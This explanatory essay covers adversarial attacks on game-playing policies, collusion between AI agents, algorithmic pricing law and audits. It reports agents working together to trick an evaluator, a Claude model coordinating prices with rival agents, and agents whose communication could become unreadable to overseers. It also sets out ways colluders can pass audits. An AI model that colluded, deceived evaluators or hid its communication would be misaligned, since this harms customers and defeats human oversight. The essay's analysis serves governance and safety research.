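Researchers first trained adversaries to exploit a fixed policy in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the best-known case, an attack on the Go program KataGo. The adversaries won over 97% of their games against KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders, even though amateur players could easily beat these adversaries. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained opponents against a range of frozen policies for a fighting game. Policies that had practised against other learners were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game,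 but the opponents eventually beat every policy more than half the time. Human players also found that a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks beat the policies fairly consistently.

This method needs changes when players can gain by cooperating. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the other player's score can simply refuse to cooperate. That is sabotage, and it shows nothing about the policy, because no policy could do well against such a partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore require the adversary to play a best reply to at least one possible partner:

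1. The adversary trains only to raise its own reward, playing with a second agent called a manipulator.
2. The manipulator learns to play in a way that teaches the adversary habits that will hurt the target policy.
3. The researchers discard the manipulator and test the adversary against the target.

A self-interested partner might expose any weakness found this way. Lauffer and colleagues used the method to find such weaknesses in trained policies for cooperative games.

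Opponents can exploit policies that adapt to their partners by steering how those policies adapt. Duersch and colleagues pointed out that common learning rules, which predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, can lose without limit in some games. The opponent repeats the move that suits it until the learner gives way. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that language models can do something similar. Two small models that trained independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both ended up defecting. The researchers then let one of them learn from how its opponent changed over five successive 20-round games. Although this model saw only the last moves and a count of earlier outcomes, it learned to steer its opponent into a position it could exploit.

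Freezing the weights doesn't remove this weakness if the policy still adapts within a game. Weis and colleagues trained an agent to find the best reply to whatever opponent it met, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned through play alone to extort the frozen one. By contrast, Piche and colleagues trained a learner against their frozen reciprocator, and the learner ended up cooperating. Nobody could read either frozen policy, so the difference came from how each responded to its partner.

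Opacity still makes an attack harder, because an opponent may need thousands of games to find a weakness. The owner can also limit how many games each partner plays or refuse to release a copy. But honest partners also need many games to learn how the agent behaves before they can trust it. An attacker with a lot to gain will play those games more readily than an honest partner who wants to make one trade. If the owner releases the weights, the attacker can practise in private without limit, while an honest reader still can't tell from the weights what the agent will do.

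Hybrid rules are open to the same attack through their learned parts. A partner could train against the network that estimates its gains until it found a kind of theft that the network scored as harmless, so the written threshold would never trigger punishment. If the estimate is accurate, the designer can calculate in advance the most that a partner could take without punishment, whereas the owner of a fully learned policy knows only how much the opponents trained so far have taken.

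## Should agents be readable to each other or only to overseers?

The case for letting agents read each other's rules depends on people wanting the agents to cooperate. Two sellers who cooperate on prices harm their customers, so an overseer acting for those customers would prefer the sellers to compete. Each seller wants to see that the other will keep its price high. The overseer also wants to see whether they will, but doesn't want the sellers to be able to read each other's rules.

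### What the cooperative AI agenda asks for

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) set out a research programme for building agents that can cooperate with each other and with people. It names understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as four things cooperation needs. Conditional commitments are the most useful kind, because they can solve the prisoner's dilemma. One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a written rule under which US states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

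The paper suggests several ways to make such commitments, including reputation, contracts and trusted hardware, and none of them requires a hand-written rule. Its discussion of voting systems and auctions comes closest to the dispute over written and learned rules. It says machine learning might produce better ones, but "at the cost of parsimony, interpretability, and closed-form provability". The paper leaves open whether that trade would be worthwhile, though it takes growing mistrust of elections as a sign that people care a lot about simplicity and transparency.

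More recent proposals for governing groups of agents include records and tests. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that platforms could require documentation of each agent's architecture, training data and objective. For open-weight models, the documentation could also cover system prompts and any extra weights used to customise the model. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* called for standard agent IDs, tests of how agents behave together (including whether they collude), continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Neither proposal recommends written rules over learned ones.

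These proposals also need someone with the authority to demand the records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents within one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last case, there may be no overseer who can inspect both sides. They also warn that communication between agents could gradually become unreadable to people. The agents would then be legible to each other but not to an overseer, which is the worst combination for anyone their cooperation might harm.

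*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* acknowledges that cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when bidders in an auction collude. But it defends the hypothesis that broad improvements in cooperative ability do more good than harm. Those who cooperate benefit directly, while improvements in the ability to threaten others tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and keep the same chance of winning. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't show that cooperation does more good than harm in any particular case, and in some markets outsiders lose far more than cooperators gain.

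### How much do agents need to know about each other?

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information two agents need to collude, with a view to safety methods in which AI systems check each other. If each system gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating with each other means staying silent. The researchers cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR on incidents earlier in 2026 in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

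Agents like these rarely see each other's full code. They may only be able to query each other, or know that they come from the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its partner, which is a list of programs the partner might be running and a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines which belief each real program produces. If every program produces the same belief, the agents learn nothing about each other and are back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Transparency is full when each agent knows for certain which program its partner is running.

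To choose a move, a program adds up the probabilities of all the partners it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. DUPOC, for example, cooperates only with partners it can prove will cooperate. Suppose a program based on DUPOC assigns a probability of 0.7 to its partner being a copy of itself and 0.3 to its partner being a program that always defects. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. Unlike the original DUPOC, it can be exploited when it cooperates, because its partner might be the defector.

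Some information doesn't help agents cooperate. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the partner but makes any move the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For instance, knowing which company made an agent gives a partner no reason to cooperate if that company could equally well have supplied a defector.

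They then tested the eight programs from their full-transparency simulations under this model. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its victim −1. The programs received one of two kinds of signal about their partners. Behavioural signals made two programs look alike if they acted alike against most opponents, and syntactic signals did so if their code was similar. The researchers measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removed. They calculated the equilibria and repeated the population simulations for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution.

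Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

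These thresholds come from eight small programs, several of them designed to reciprocate, so the exact figures probably don't apply to real systems. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths mentioned earlier. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not all at once. Under either assumption, agents can collude without seeing each other's full code, so an overseer who wants to prevent collusion can't rely on hiding the code if agents can learn enough about each other in other ways.

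### A pricing rule that rivals can read

Suppose two shops use software to price similar goods that cost them nothing. Each sells 12 units a day, minus 2 for every euro in its own price, plus 1 for every euro in its rival's price.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **€6** | €6 | €36 | €36 |
| **€4.50** | €6 | €40.50 | €27 |
| **€4.50** | €4.50 | €33.75 | €33.75 |
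| **€4** | €4 | €32 | €32 |

If both shops charge €6, either can gain by cutting its price to €4.50. If each keeps choosing its best price given the other's, they end up at €4. Now suppose shop B follows a rule of charging €6 or matching shop A's price, whichever is lower. If B reacts almost immediately, cutting to €4.50 lowers A's profit from €36 to €33.75, so A does best to charge €6.

This is essentially tit-for-tat with prices. The rule is short, clear and forgiving, and it makes cooperation A's best reply. Compared with prices of €4, the two shops together gain €8 a day, while their customers lose €28 from paying more and buying less.

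*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models pricing software as a mapping from the rival's price to the firm's own. The software reacts quickly and commits the firm to its rule until the next update. A rival can learn the rule without seeing the code by trying different prices and watching the response. The cost of learning it grows at most in proportion to the number of possible prices. Each firm can therefore choose its algorithm as a best response to the other's, as if both had published them.

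*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, describes a model by Brown and MacKay in which a very simple rule, setting a firm's price as a straight-line function of its rival's price, can sustain fully collusive prices. This requires that each firm can observe the other's price and can't change its own algorithm too quickly. Brown and MacKay also examined hourly prices for allergy drugs at five US online retailers in 2018 and 2019. Retailers with faster software responded quickly to the slower ones' price changes and consistently charged less. The review notes that a slower firm might choose to stay slow because it would earn more than if both firms reacted equally fast and competed, though still less than its rival.

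### Policies that learn to keep prices high

Learned policies can produce the same result without anyone writing a matching rule. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues let simulated sellers set prices using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The sellers couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other reciprocated by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

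*Learning to Charge More* (2025) found that high prices don't always depend on punishment, so tests for punishment can miss them. Q-learning sellers can settle permanently on high prices without communicating, sharing data or being told to collude. The high price lasts only if every firm's policy ranks it first, so a single firm whose policy ranks another price first can move the market away from it.

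*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single price would have. A second seller chooses its strategy with that algorithm in mind. Prices end up close to monopoly level, even if the second seller's strategy never responds to what the first one does. Someone who read that strategy would find no threat in it. Making rules readable may therefore fail to prevent collusion, because even a perfectly legible rule can give no sign of its effect on the market.

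*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists several studies of real markets in which pricing algorithms appear to have raised prices, including one of US apartment rentals. Another, by Assad and colleagues, examined German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing software spread from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations.

Language models can be easier to catch if they collude in plain English. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted internally that "my pricing coordination worked". An overseer with access to those messages and notes could see what happened. But the paper also warns that agents may communicate in ways people can't interpret,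 and that it may be impossible to tell whether such a system intended to collude.

### What courts and regulators look for

Under US competition law, the legality of high prices depends mainly on whether firms agreed to fix them, whatever kind of algorithm they used. *Learning to Charge More* contrasts the *Topkins* case, in which people selling posters on Amazon illegally agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement, with autonomous algorithms that set high prices without ever communicating. Those high prices are generally lawful. The same reasoning would probably protect two shops that adopted matching rules independently, even if anyone could read the rules.

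Recent cases have focused on shared data. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used a common pricing platform. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the court let the case proceed because the hotels allegedly gave the platform current, non-public information, knew that their competitors did too, and usually followed its recommendations. In September, a Justice Department official advised companies to "know what data go in" to their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The official added that a criminal case requires proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

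The best-known dispute involves RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. In the third quarter of 2026, the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case, and a court allowed a group of states to pursue their own claims. In Morrison Foerster's account, none of these cases depends on whether the algorithm was written by hand or trained.

Some lawmakers have tried to restrict the software itself. San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-setting in 2024. A ban doesn't require anyone to understand the algorithms, but it also rules out those that would lower rents. New York restricted the practice too, but a federal court blocked part of its law on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November.

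### Auditing prices instead of code

An auditor can also look for collusion in a seller's prices and sales. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) presents a test that needs no access to the algorithm, so it applies equally to written and learned rules. The test estimates the seller's calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one while everyone else's prices stayed the same.

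In the example above, a shop that charges €6 against a rival's €6 could have earned €4.50 more each day by charging €4.50, so it has high regret and fails the test. A shop that charges €4 against €4 couldn't have done better, so it passes. The test doesn't look for threats or punishments, so it could also catch sellers that keep prices high without them. If the data don't show how much the seller would have sold at some price, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with what it knows.

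A weaker test would compare the seller's earnings only with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. Hartline and colleagues showed that one seller could manipulate another into charging high prices while both passed that test.

The audit flags reciprocity itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner could have gained 2 more points in every round by defecting, if the partner's moves had stayed the same. The player would fail the audit, even though it was doing the best it could against a partner who retaliates. The audit is useful only where people have already decided that cooperation is harmful.

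A seller can also pass an audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. If a shop's goods cost €3 each, €6 would be its best price against a rival charging €6. An auditor who knows only that the cost is between zero and €3 would therefore have to pass a shop that charges €6. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, which showed high regret when the auditor knew their costs precisely and low regret when it allowed for a wide range of costs. They recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in each market, which takes much more work than running a standard test.

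### Who should see the rule?

The right level of disclosure depends on who the agents' cooperation would harm. If two companies' agents swap useful data and nobody else is affected, making their rules readable to each other helps both companies. The choice is harder when the agents could cooperate in ways that harm someone else.

One option is to disclose the rule only to overseers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* discusses "structured transparency", which uses cryptography to let someone use information for a narrow purpose while keeping it otherwise private. A regulator could inspect a seller's code, weights and prompts without revealing anything about them to rivals. But in a repeated market, rivals can learn the rule from the seller's prices, and the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study learned to collude without reading each other's policies. Secrecy does more to prevent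 collusion in one-off encounters, but honest partners also have the greatest need to read the rule in those encounters.

Another option is for an agent to prove one property and keep everything else private, for example with a zero-knowledge proof. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable changes suggests which properties are safe to reveal. If an agent proves that it never leaks customer data, its partner learns nothing about whether it will cooperate, as long as cooperators and defectors could both provide that proof. But a cartel would want proof that a seller will match any price cut.

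It is hard to choose a property that rules out collusion. A regulator might ask sellers to prove that they never punish a price cut, but prices can stay high without punishment. Requiring proof that a seller ignores its rivals' prices altogether would rule out the matching rule, but it would also stop a seller from undercutting a rival in response to its price, which is normal competition. It still wouldn't guarantee low prices, because the second seller in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* can keep them high without responding to the first.

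The third option is to publish the rules and audit the results. Customers could then see that a shop matches price cuts, and honest partners could see whom to trust. But publication would show colluding firms exactly what the others will do and help them notice if one deviated. Auditors would have to catch the harm afterwards, and a seller might pass the audit by exaggerating its costs.

It may be better to publish the market's rules than the agents' rules. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes this for language-model agents that collude in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce. The agents face explicit, enforceable outside constraints, so each can know what is forbidden without reading the others' policies. This system doesn't depend on how the agents were built, but it needs an institution that can observe them and impose penalties. There may be no such institution when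 agents from different organisations meet on the open internet.
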